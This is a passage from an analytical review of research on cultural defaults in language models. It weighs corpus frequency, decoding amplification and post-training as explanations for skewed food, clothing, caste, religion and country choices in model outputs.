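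OLMo-7B has learned some connections between cultures and food, since 43 per cent of its answers about Mexicans consisted of memorised items. But we can infer little from the correlation about how strongly learning depends on the number of documents. A count of zero also doesn't show that the model never learned a culture's dishes, because a dish with a probability of 0.1 per cent would have only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in 300 completions. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer OLMo models and found signs that they hold many rare facts that they fail to state.

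### Rice, chicken and shirts

Only 98 foods, including rice and chicken, and 110 garments, including shirts and jeans, were generic, but they made up 79 per cent of the answers about food and 91 per cent of those about clothing. Memorised items made up 4 per cent of the food answers and less than 1 per cent of the clothing answers.

Li and colleagues attribute this to frequency. They argue that "shirt" occurs so often in the training data that the model produces it in place of garments more specific to the culture. Generic items with higher corpus counts did tend to appear for more cultures, with correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing. This is better evidence than the correlation for memorised items, because the number of cultures comes only from the model's output. The food correlation is not very robust, though, since it fell to 0.36 when Li and colleagues counted documents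 instead of single occurrences.

They also report that almost all generic garments are at least 1,000 times as frequent as memorised ones, but this figure overstates the usual gap. They divided each generic item's count by the count of every memorised item in turn and averaged the ratios, so the rarest memorised items raise the average most. If "shirt" occurred a million times and two memorised garments occurred 100,000 and 100 times, the ratios would be 10 and 10,000, and the average about 5,000.

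A bigger difficulty is that the generic answers may be true. The prompt asks what the neighbour is *probably* wearing, and for most people in most countries a shirt is a better guess than traditional dress. A model that put every Japanese neighbour in a kimono would be worse. Li and colleagues accept that generic items are not necessarily wrong, but regard them as undesirable because they are uninformative. That is a reasonable view of what a model should write, but it does not explain why models give generic answers. People write about shirts because they wear them, so a model that had learned what people wear would give much the same answers as one that followed word counts.

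Things that are common in life but rare in text, or the reverse, could show whether a model's defaults follow frequency in text or in life. Nearly everyone wears socks, for example, but writers seldom mention them. Surveys of what people in different countries eat would provide a similar test for food.

The American answers also fit poorly with the idea that the model gives generic items when it knows little about a culture. The United States is among the most frequently mentioned cultures, yet generic items made up nearly 96 per cent of the answers about American clothing. China also has a higher generic share than Trinidad in the table above.

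One explanation is that the generic items are the American ones. Jeans and T-shirts are typical American clothes, but people now wear them almost everywhere, so documents link them to many countries and no country stands out. MEMOED would then class the majority variant as belonging to no culture. If so, a Yemeni neighbour in jeans could be either a realistic guess or an American default, and the label does not distinguish the two.

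Counting the documents that name each culture adds to this problem, because people rarely name their own. An American food blogger writes "dinner", not "American dinner". *The Culture Funnel* (2026), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, used a model to tag cultural content in 5.6 million training samples and found that India was the most frequent place in that content. Yet few people would say that models default to Indian habits. How often text names a culture is evidently a poor measure of how much text its members write, and the amount they write may matter more for defaults.

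Two later studies suggest that generic answers also depend on the task. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) had models adapt recipes to different countries and compared the results with recipes by people. The models converged on onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour, largely regardless of culture. Most cuisines use these ingredients, but the human recipes provide a standard of comparison that Li and colleagues lacked. In one example, the model used more typically Jamaican ingredients than the human cook, whose recipe was more balanced, so models can evidently be too specific as well.

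*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that put the same questions about food, currency and other subjects to eight models for each of 170 countries. All eight treated food as being as specific to each country as its currency. The 80 people in the comparison expected more overlap, at least for convenience foods. A model may then give a stereotype when the question is about a country's food, but rice when the question is what a neighbour will have for dinner. Word counts alone do not predict that difference unless they include only texts that resemble each question.

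### Items from other cultures

In answers about one culture, OLMo-7B also named dishes and clothes that MEMOED assigned to other cultures. On average, these items made up 11 per cent of the answers about food and 4 per cent of those about clothing. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

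Part of this again follows from the labels, because a culture with 58 foods labelled as memorised has more foods that could appear in answers about other cultures than a culture with two. Anything that inflates the number of labels will therefore inflate the number of these appearances too. The average number of appearances per memorised item would be a fairer measure.

Cultures with fewer documents about food tended to "borrow" more foods (a correlation of −0.52), but the correlation for clothing was only −0.10. Li and colleagues traced the weak clothing result partly to Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have plenty of documents but borrowed many garments from Iran.

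One of these garments was the hijab. Women in Egypt and Saudi Arabia wear it too, so the model was hardly wrong. The documents that mention the hijab with both Iran and Saudi Arabia are largely about women's rights, government and politics. Iran probably got the label because of news coverage of its dress laws. MEMOED likewise counts biryani in Pakistan as borrowed from India, and churrasco, a style of grilled meat, in Uruguay as borrowed from Brazil.

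Li and colleagues counted 19 per cent of the food in the answers about Trinidad and Tobago as borrowed, including channa from Pakistan and chow mein from China. But channa, a chickpea curry, is the filling of doubles, probably the country's best-known street food, and Trinidadians cook their own chow mein. Both dishes reflect the country's Indian and Chinese communities. Some answers that seem to replace a culture that is rare in the training data with a more frequent one therefore describe the rare culture correctly.

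Other cases of attributing one culture's items to another are harder to justify. OLMo-7B described neighbours from Kenya and El Salvador as wearing kimonos. Li and colleagues suggest that items spread when documents discuss two cultures together. Documents that mentioned both Japan and Kenya covered travel, fashion and art, but the keywords for Japan and El Salvador included "martial", "dell" and "laptop", so those documents were probably about unrelated subjects.

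Frequency may well explain why the model produced a kimono rather than a Mongolian deel. Fame might also explain it, since the kimono is one of the best-known garments in the world. A test to separate the two explanations would need items that are famous but rarely mentioned in the corpus, or often mentioned but not famous. It would also have to exclude borrowed items that people from the borrowing culture recognise as their own.

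### Newer models with searchable data

Researchers could now repeat the study on much better models. Olmo 3 was released with its complete training data and snapshots from every stage, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists Marin and Apertus as other models with published data. No one appears to have rerun MEMOED on any of them. Apertus would be especially useful because its developers assembled a different corpus. If the frequency explanation is right, the generic and borrowed items should shift with the counts in each corpus.

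Repeating the prompts after post-training would also show whether Li and colleagues' results apply to the chatbots people use. Post-training may change the results. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that measured bias in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model roughly doubled with training on example answers and kept growing in later stages.

Other studies avoid MEMOED's main flaw by linking corpus counts to outcomes measured without using those counts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that an OLMo model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if it appeared often in Dolma. The relationship held in 12 languages and appeared early in training. But the model also got many rare facts right in languages other than English, mainly by carrying them over from another language.

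Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tried to separate text frequency from fame in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data for two Olmo 3 models, and asked the models which of two items was more popular. The models' rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. Wikipedia page views, their measure of real popularity, correlated with the counts at 0.76. All three figures are probably inflated, because the sample contained only the most and least frequent items of each type.

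The rarer half of the sample is more informative because page views there were almost unrelated to the counts (0.10), yet the models' judgements still followed the counts slightly (0.28 and 0.31). This suggests that text frequency has a weak effect on the judgements, separate from fame. Mozafari and colleagues do not report how well the judgements matched page views, which would be the natural comparison. Judging that one thing is more popular than another is also different from putting it in a story unprompted.

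*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the closest later work on culture, concerns moral questions. It used *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, on answers by OLMo 2 32B in six languages. About 89 per cent of the matching web documents for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85 per cent of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. The match in language is nearly automatic, since a Spanish sentence can hardly match an English document word for word. The match in culture is less trivial, with the matching documents for Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers coming mostly from the corresponding regions and a small share from English-speaking Western countries.

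Even so, the model's moral reasoning was similar across the six languages and fitted local values only loosely. A simple frequency explanation does not easily account for this, since local text should have produced answers closer to local values. However, the tracing method may have missed the text that shaped the answers, because only about 3 per cent of the words in the English answers matched the training data.

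## Amplification: when output is more one-sided than the data

Many reported defaults look more one-sided than the training text is likely to be. Frequency in that text can explain which variant a model favours without explaining why the others almost disappear. One proposed explanation is amplification, in which the majority variant has a modest lead in the training text and the model or its settings widen that lead until the other variants rarely appear in the output.

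### What decoding does to a lead

Temperature is the simplest way to amplify a lead. If the model gives a variant the probability *p*, its chance of appearing at temperature *T* is proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*).

Dividing each variant's value by the sum for all the variants gives its actual chance of appearing. With original probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent and *T* = 0.5, the values are 0.75² = 0.5625 and 0.25² = 0.0625, so the majority variant appears 0.5625 / 0.625 = 90 per cent of the time. Odds of 3 to 1 have become 9 to 1. The table gives the majority variant's share of the output, in per cent, for four different leads.

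| Model's probability | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.25 | *T* approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 54 | 58 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 100 |
| 75 | 75 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| 95 | 95 | 99.7 | over 99.9 | 100 |

A low temperature can make a solid lead overwhelming, but it does little to widen a narrow one. Raising a 52 per cent probability to 98 per cent would require a temperature of about 0.02, which is almost the same as always choosing the most likely token.

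The formula treats each variant as a single option, but a community usually has many names, dishes and rituals. A temperature below 1 favours the most probable token, which may not belong to the most common community. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first name in a story settles the characters' religion, and that Hindu names have a total probability of 75 per cent and Muslim names a total of 25 per cent. If there is only one Hindu name and the Muslim share is split evenly among five, a temperature of 0.5 makes 98 per cent of the stories Hindu. If the Hindu share is instead split evenly among fifteen names and there is only one Muslim name, the same temperature makes 62 per cent of the stories Muslim.

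Many programs also cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. One common method, called top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90 per cent, and discards the rest. If two variants have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, the method keeps both and their shares do not change. If the probabilities are 92 and 8 per cent, the first variant reaches the threshold alone, so the second never appears.

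In a longer text, an early choice affects later ones. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write short love stories about a nurse at temperature 1, about 200 for each opening. When the story began "At the altar, the nurse and", the nurse was male in 2 per cent of the stories. Adding "his partner" raised this to 87 per cent, and the share of same-sex couples rose from 3 to 20 per cent.

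This makes individual stories consistent, but it does not by itself make the set more one-sided. If the first marker is Hindu in 80 per cent of stories and all the others follow it, 80 per cent of the stories will be Hindu. Some amplification can occur if later choices sometimes revert to the default. In Rios-Sialer's experiment, the nurse turned out to be a woman in 12 per cent of the stories that began with "his partner", but a man in 1 per cent of those that began with "her partner".

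### Caste and religion in GPT-4's stories

Seth and colleagues make the best-known claim of amplification in cultural defaults. They show that General castes appear in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about Indian births, weddings and deaths at a rate far above their share of the population. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story about a ritual "from the state of" Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh, and half also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant.

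Each prompt came in three versions. The baseline asked for a story without showing the model any earlier ones. The other two included the stories it had already written and asked for "another" or "a different" story. None mentioned religious or caste diversity. GPT-4 wrote 100 stories for each combination of ritual, state and prompt version.

Seth and colleagues coded the stories by hand. They inferred religion from details such as Vedic chants or a mosque, and looked up each caste in official lists. About 8 per cent of the stories they coded for religion had no clear affiliation, and they generally left these out.

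The table shows the percentage of birth stories with General castes. The figures come from the paper's charts, where the gaps differ by a point or two from those given in the text.

| State | Population | Baseline | "Another" | "Different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

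With 100 stories per cell, chance could move a figure near 50 per cent by about ten points either way. The baseline excess is much larger in every state. In Tamil Nadu, General castes appeared at ten times their share of the population. The Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged middle castes, are 70 per cent of the state's population but appeared in 46 per cent of the baseline stories. Scheduled Castes, which include the Dalits, are 24 per cent of the population but appeared in 2 per cent of the stories.

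Religion was even more one-sided. In Uttar Pradesh, where 80 per cent of the population is Hindu and 19 per cent is Muslim, every wedding story with a clear religion was Hindu for all three prompts. Tamil Nadu's wedding stories were also all Hindu.

Seth and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has a "winner-takes-all" tendency, in which "even marginal statistical advantages lead to near-total exclusion of other identities". They think GPT-4 overrepresents majorities relative to their likely share of the training data.

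### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues had only the census for comparison, so they measured how far the output departed from the population and inferred that it also departed from the training text. The inference could be right for religion, but the caste results do not fit a simple version of it.

Sharpening can widen a group's lead but cannot reverse it, at least if each group counts as one option. If GPT-4 had started from Tamil Nadu's population shares and amplified them, the Other Backward Classes would have accounted for nearly all the stories and General castes for less than 5 per cent of them. So if GPT-4 amplified a lead, that lead must have been in text share or prestige.

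The narrow leads in Tamil Nadu are also hard to reconcile with the theory. In the baseline stories from the state, General castes led the Other Backward Classes by 52 to 46 per cent for births and 54 to 43 for weddings, and trailed by 28 to 61 for deaths. A strong winner-takes-all tendency should rarely produce results as close as those for births and weddings, because it would turn all but the narrowest leads in the training data into very large ones. The 84 per cent share of General castes in Uttar Pradesh's wedding stories looks more like the result of such a tendency, but it could also reflect a large share of the training text.

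The decoding settings rule out the simplest source of amplification. Seth and colleagues used the default settings, including a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They do not state a top-p threshold, but OpenAI's default cuts nothing off. Random sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the diversity in the model's own probabilities, although Seth and colleagues suggest that the model produces what is statistically likely instead of reproducing the diversity of its data. Any amplification therefore happened before GPT-4 began to write, most plausibly in post-training.

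The amplification may also have been smaller than a comparison with the census suggests. Seth and colleagues argue that the training data must include plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims, since Wikipedia and similar sources do. That is very likely true, but amplification should be measured against the Muslim share of passages that resemble the prompt. People writing in English about a Muslim wedding in Uttar Pradesh may well call it a Muslim wedding or a *nikah*, but may just call a Hindu one a wedding. A prompt that mentions no religion would then resemble mostly Hindu text.

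None of the roughly 100 baseline stories from Uttar Pradesh depicted a Muslim wedding, so the model's probability of writing one was probably below about 3 per cent. Amplification isn't needed to explain this if Muslim weddings make up less than 3 per cent of comparable passages in the training data, but a share of 10 or 15 per cent would imply a lot of it. Nobody can check the share for GPT-4, but researchers could ask an open model such as Olmo 3 for the same stories and count how often Muslim weddings appear in comparable passages of its training data.

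The same count would help to show whether the General castes' lead comes from their share of the text or from their prestige. Some details of the stories suggest prestige. The caste names that stood out in the baseline stories about deaths included Brahmin in Uttar Pradesh and Rajput in Rajasthan, and words such as "respected" and "revered" were more common in those stories than in the ones that followed a request for variety. The baseline wedding stories were full of words like "regal" and "opulent". But GPT-4 may have learned these words from texts about Brahmins and Rajputs, which would be an effect of text.

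GPT-4's stories clearly over-represent marriages between castes, which are rare in real life. Seth and colleagues treat General castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes as three groups, and by their count only 2 to 14 per cent of real marriages in the four states cross group lines. The share in GPT-4's stories was far higher in every state. One possible reason is that forbidden love makes a better story, so fiction that mentions caste may contain many such couples. If so, the census would again be a poor guide to how often they appear in the training text.

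Seth and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 chose the bride's and groom's castes independently. Their figures give this some support. Independent choice from the mix of castes in the baseline wedding stories would produce mixed-caste couples in roughly 18 per cent of stories in Rajasthan, 25 per cent in Uttar Pradesh, 51 per cent in Tamil Nadu and 53 per cent in Odisha. The actual rates put the four states in the same order. If GPT-4 did choose independently, the first partner's caste had little influence on the second's, even though over 90 per cent of the stories kept to a single religion.

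### Asking for another story

A vague request for variety should have little effect on a default that is hard to dislodge. Such requests mostly had little effect on the religious default, but the word "another" was often enough to overturn the caste default. In Rajasthan, it cut the General castes' share of death stories from 78 to 7 per cent, well below their 27 per cent share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, it cut their share of death stories from 77 to 23 per cent, close to their 20 per cent share of the population, but had almost no effect on the birth stories.

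The most extreme change was in Odisha's death stories. The share of religions other than Hinduism and Islam, mainly tribal ones, rose from 17 per cent at baseline to 54 per cent with "another" and 97 per cent with "different", although only 4 per cent of the state's population follows them. Many of these stories called the ritual "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the highest share of invented caste names, 18 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent in the other states.

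These results are hard to interpret because each follow-up prompt contained the earlier stories, which the model could copy as well as avoid. A few stories about tribal funerals may have made another one more likely, much as "his partner" made a male nurse more likely. Unlike the baseline stories, the 100 stories in such a series are not independent observations, so the significance tests, which treat them as independent, overstate the certainty of the results.

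### Newer models and other winners

No one seems to have repeated the caste study on a 2026 model. *TALES* (2025) is closer in subject than most later work. Its 108 annotators, from 71 regions of India, checked stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages for cultural errors, but did not count how often each community appeared.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, invent doctors, cleaners, chief executives and others in 12 countries, and compared the results with population figures. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 per cent of the invented American chief executives were women. Women hold 33 per cent of such jobs in the United States, and training text very probably mentions more male chief executives than female ones. The output was nearly as one-sided as GPT-4's Hindu weddings,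 but it favoured what is almost certainly the minority variant in the text. A model can therefore almost exclude one variant even when the variant it favours is not the more common one in its training text. In this case, post-training may have encouraged the models to avoid the stereotype.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the six models for characters with a stated ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and compared the results with each country's population. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. A model that always chose the country's largest group would have scored at most about 0.35, because that group makes up much of the population. So the models must often have chosen smaller groups, contrary to a general winner-takes-all tendency.

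However, an instruction to state four identities may itself prompt a model to write about minorities. Without that instruction, the characters' ethnicity, religion and orientation usually appeared too rarely to compare. Zheng and colleagues counted only explicit statements, so they would not have classed a story full of Hindu ritual as Hindu unless it named the religion. The study therefore provides little evidence about what these models would write if asked to describe an Indian wedding.

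Zheng and colleagues mainly argue that a census is not automatically the right standard for fiction. Someone who wants stories to represent a country's residents might choose it, but a simulation of the workforce would need employment figures. Testing the frequency explanation instead requires comparing the output with the training text or, if that is unavailable, with what people write when they get the same prompt.

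*Neutrality Bites* (2026) used human writing in this way to study the gender of animal characters in 23,800 stories by six models. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65 per cent of its stories, compared with 40 per cent of similar stories completed by people. But the average for the six models was 41 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it male in 34 per cent. If human writing is a fair stand-in for the training text, some models exaggerated the male default and others did not. Nayeem and Rafiei's figures also show that amplification is not universal, since the American share for American English was almost the same in the corpora and the answers.

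### Amplification with a known mixture

Measuring amplification directly requires knowing how often each option appears in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their own data for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, so they knew these shares. They studied opinions and post-training, however, rather than cultural variants and pretraining. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They made 25 reworded versions of each question and attached one group's answer to a fixed proportion of them, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the examples.

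Models trained on these example answers alone favoured the majority group about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the unbalanced mixtures. The group's average share of those mixtures was 75 per cent, and the models exceeded it by 13 to 17 percentage points.

This apparent amplification may not come from the models' probabilities, because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most likely answer, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to zero. Under that method, a model that had learned the 75 per cent share exactly for every question would have given the majority answer every time, and the tested models gave it less often than that.

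Liu and colleagues also report amplification, though less of it, when they use the models' full probabilities. This check is weaker than it seems because it compares the models with the real answers of the two groups, which are often similar. Suppose that 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans choose an answer, and that this answer makes up 75 per cent of a model's training examples. If the model gives the answer a probability of 75 per cent, it has reproduced its training data exactly. But it is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so it gets the maximum score for agreeing with Democrats, which counts as amplification. Comparing the probability of each answer with its share of the training examples would avoid this problem.

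Two other results suggest that models' output is not always more skewed than their training data. On questions the training examples had not covered, the models' answers usually shifted less than the mixture did. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, their choices followed the mixture closely.

### What people do with uneven frequencies

People also sometimes match the frequencies they observe and sometimes exaggerate them. Researchers call the exaggeration regularization. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) describes a 1957 experiment in which adults guessed which light would flash next. When one of two lights flashed 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, people guessed the first about 60 per cent of the time. With three lights, they guessed the most frequent light more often than it flashed.

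In a 2009 experiment, adults learned an invented language in which each noun came with its main determiner, a word like "the", 60 per cent of the time. Other determiners shared the remaining 40 per cent. People used the main determiner with 70 per cent of nouns when there were two others, and with nearly 90 per cent when there were sixteen. They had heard it equally often in both cases, so the difference came from the number of alternatives.

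Temperature has a similar effect. At *T* = 0.5, a form with a 60 per cent share would rise to 82 per cent against two equal rivals and to 97 per cent against sixteen. The similarity suggests another reason why General castes might appear often in stories, though it does not show that people and models share a mechanism. The Other Backward Classes include a great many castes, and each may be rare in text even if together they are common. A few well-known names, such as Brahmin and Rajput, could then be more common than any single rival, and sharpening would increase their share. Since Seth and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, the sharpening would have to have happened during training.

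Ferdinand and colleagues' own experiment suggests where people lose the variety. They showed 512 adults either marbles drawn from containers or objects named with made-up words, and had them track one or six containers or objects at a time. They measured regularization as a loss of entropy, which is highest when all variants are equally common and zero when only one remains. If the shares of two variants change from 75 and 25 per cent to 90 and 10, entropy falls by 42 per cent, from 0.81 to 0.47 bits.

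People regularized more when they had to track six things at once, and more with words than with marbles. Both factors also affected how people learned the frequencies, but variety was lost only through changes people made when producing their own answers. A language model would behave in much the same way if it learned accurately how often each option appears in the text and then wrote at a low temperature. Researchers need a model's probabilities as well as its finished stories to tell whether it does this.

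## Post-training as the cause

If GPT-4's stories were more one-sided than its training text, post-training probably added the extra skew. Some researchers make the stronger claim that post-training creates the default itself. They argue that a base model spreads its probability over many variants, and the training that turns it into a chatbot makes one or two dominate.

Models are usually trained first on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then on judgements, which is called preference training here. Either stage could favour a variant, but the frequency explanation covers only what the model learns from the examples.

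### How examples and judgements can favour a variant

Like pretraining, fine-tuning makes the model favor whichever variant is more common in the data. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, but they come later and look much more like the conversations the model will have. If most examples that describe a festival describe a Japanese one, the model will probably learn to describe Japanese festivals by default. Frequency would still be the cause, but in the fine-tuning data. Many example answers also come from other chatbots, so one model's default can pass to the next.

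Preference training depends on differences between answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If both answers contain "color", DPO does not directly favor or penalize that spelling, however often it occurs in the data. A variant becomes more likely only if it is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

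Raters could cause such a difference by preferring text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They found that, among answers rated equally correct, people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

A short calculation shows what this would do to a default. Suppose that the model gives an answer the probability *p*₀ before preference training, and that a constant *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the answer earns a reward *r*, its best new probability is proportional to

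*p*₀ exp(*r* / *β*).

If all the answers are equally good and raters add a bonus of *α* log *p*₀ for familiarity, this becomes

*p*₀^(1 + *α*/*β*).

This is the temperature formula with *T* = 1 / (1 + *α*/*β*). When *α* equals *β*, a probability of 75 per cent rises to 90 per cent, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. But the change is in the model's own probabilities, so sampling at temperature 1 does not undo it. Typicality bias could therefore explain why GPT-4 wrote such one-sided stories at temperature 1.

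In this case, frequency would still determine which variant the model favours, but how strongly the model favours it would depend on the raters' taste. Frequency would play no part if raters favoured a variant for its prestige or to follow the developer's guidelines.

The evidence for typicality bias concerns whole answers, so raters may prefer a likelier answer partly because it is clearer, not just because it is more familiar. A better test for cultural defaults would have raters choose between answers that differ only in a cultural variant, such as "colour" or "color". Familiarity should also depend on the rater, since an Indian rater presumably reads "colour" more often than an American one.

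### Chatbots that choose Japan

The best evidence for post-training comes from an unexpected default. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models 1,320 questions about culture in an unspecified place, such as what values shape family life there. The questions covered 66 subjects, from manners to trade, and the researchers instructed the models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. They wrote the questions with help from GPT-5.1, checked them, and translated them into 23 other languages.

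Eight chat models answered, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. It was right in 98 per cent of the 264 cases the researchers checked by hand.

Depending on the model, between 43 and 78 per cent of references were to countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and they tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even in English, the eight models together named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. India was third with 695.

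The amount of English web text about each country does not predict this. Cohere tagged a sample of English web text and found that 18 per cent of the cultural documents with an identifiable location were about the United States and 8 per cent about India. Japan was not in the top five, so its share was at most 3.4 per cent.

However, the English writing most like the prompt introduces a country's customs to outsiders, and it may well cover Japan more often than the United States. An instruction to choose a place may also lead the model to pick an interesting example instead of an ordinary one. A model that picks Japan here might still set a story in Ohio if nobody asked it to choose. The ranking also varied by subject, with the United States ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan falling to third or fourth place on politics and history.

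### The stage at which Japan appears

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then asked eight openly available models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families the English questions, testing each model before and after post-training. Mentions of Japan rose after post-training in all eight models. On average, Japan's share of mentions among the twelve countries in the results rose from 15 to 33 per cent.

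They conclude that post-training sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States, but their figures support this only for Japan. The American share barely changed on average, from 31 per cent before to 33 per cent after. It rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. Those models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, also shifted strongly towards China, with mentions of the country rising from 32 to 310 in the smallest. Post-training therefore moved models in different directions, which is what one would expect if developers used different examples.

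Some OLMo models also have a public version from after fine-tuning but before preference training. The final versions have been through preference training and further reinforcement learning. The table shows each country's percentage of the mentions of the same twelve countries, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Japan, base | Japan, after fine-tuning | Japan, final | US, base | US, after fine-tuning | US, final |
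|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 8 | 37 | 44 | 45 | 20 | 16 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 8 | 46 | 33 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 53 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9 | 34 | 23 | 32 | 37 | 39 |

The largest changes came with fine-tuning, before the models were trained on judgements of their own answers. In OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuning mainly favoured the United States. Later training changed the shares much less and in no consistent direction.

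Typicality bias fits these results poorly. It should have increased the leading country's share during preference training, but that share rose clearly in only one of the four models. It also does not easily explain why Japan overtook the United States in Olmo 3, since sharpening does not normally reverse a lead. Sharpening could do so if American answers were split among many places, such as Texas and New Orleans, while Japanese ones all named Japan. But that sharpening would have to have happened during fine-tuning, when no rater was choosing between the model's answers.

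The comparison between base models and later versions is imperfect because the two groups received different prompts. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so their prompt included four worked examples, two of which chose a country and described its religion. The chat models got only the question and the instruction. Base models also failed to name a usable place in an average of 243 of the 1,320 answers, compared with 13 for the chat models. As a check, the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the base models' prompt. The answers changed somewhat, especially in the smaller models, but Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt alone probably does not explain the shift.

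### What the fine-tuning examples contain

The timing points to the example answers, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine them. Cohere examined the prompts in one relevant set, the instruction examples released with Olmo 3. It tagged 65 per cent of the documents in the pretraining sample as having cultural content, compared with 12 per cent of the Olmo 3 examples, 18 per cent of the UltraFeedback preference data and under 1 per cent of a set of reasoning problems.

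Much of this difference comes from subject matter, since about two-fifths of the tagged Olmo 3 examples were mathematics. But the cultural share was also lower within the same subject. In the humanities and arts, it was 88 per cent in the pretraining sample and 49 per cent in the Olmo 3 examples.

The true decline is probably smaller than these figures. The pretraining sample included 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each of 79 other languages, so it was far more multilingual than typical pretraining data. For post-training data, the tags covered only the prompts, which are much shorter than web documents and have less room for cultural references. People also often disagreed with one another, and with the tagging model, about what counts as cultural.

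A smaller amount of cultural content does not by itself favour any one culture, because every country's share could fall equally. The effect depends on which variants appear in the examples that remain. India was the most common location in the cultural prompts from the Olmo 3 examples, yet after fine-tuning, Olmo 3 named Japan about four times as often as India.

This counts against the simplest version of late frequency, in which the model chooses whatever country the prompts mention most. But a prompt that asks about "a traditional festival" has no location to tag, and its example answer may describe a festival in Kyoto. Since the examples are public, researchers could collect the prompts that name no place and count how often each country appears in the answers. If Japan leads by a wide margin, frequency is a good explanation. Otherwise, fine-tuning may have taught the model to write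 like a helpful guide, and pretraining text in that style may favour Japan.

Cohere also tested whether more cultural examples would help. It translated a set of examples into many languages and further trained Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the 15 per cent that the tags marked as cultural. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms and fell by 0.8 points on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In a separate experiment, Cohere trained the base version on all the examples with the tags attached. Accuracy rose by 8 points on social norms and fell by 1 point on everyday knowledge. A shortage of cultural examples therefore seems unlikely to be the whole problem. But these tests measure whether answers are right, so a model could improve on them without changing its defaults.

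### Losing the user's variety of English

Post-training might also make a model less likely to keep a variant the user has already chosen. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five models rewrite 1,490 emails, posts and news texts. Most were in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, and the rest were in American English. The researchers looked for 108 cultural markers, such as "kindly" and "do the needful" in Indian English.

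When prompted to make a text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 72 per cent of the markers of politeness and social position, 56 per cent of the grammatical markers and 37 per cent of the distinctive words. Prompting them to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29 per cent.

The size of the loss is unclear. These figures imply that the models removed 53 per cent of all markers under the first prompt, but the paper also gives an average loss of under 12 per cent for that prompt. The average may include texts with no markers, counted as zero loss, although the paper says these were excluded. There were only 624 markers in the 1,490 texts, so most texts had none.

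Navneet and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible, but they tested no base models, so they cannot separate its effect from that of pretraining. Their main prompt also asked for a more professional email, and a human editor given that task might well replace "do the needful" too. The study had no human rewrites for comparison.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) did compare training stages in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations and similar help, and produced versions of each in Standard American English and other varieties. They then measured how much the models' replies differed between versions, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they did not differ.

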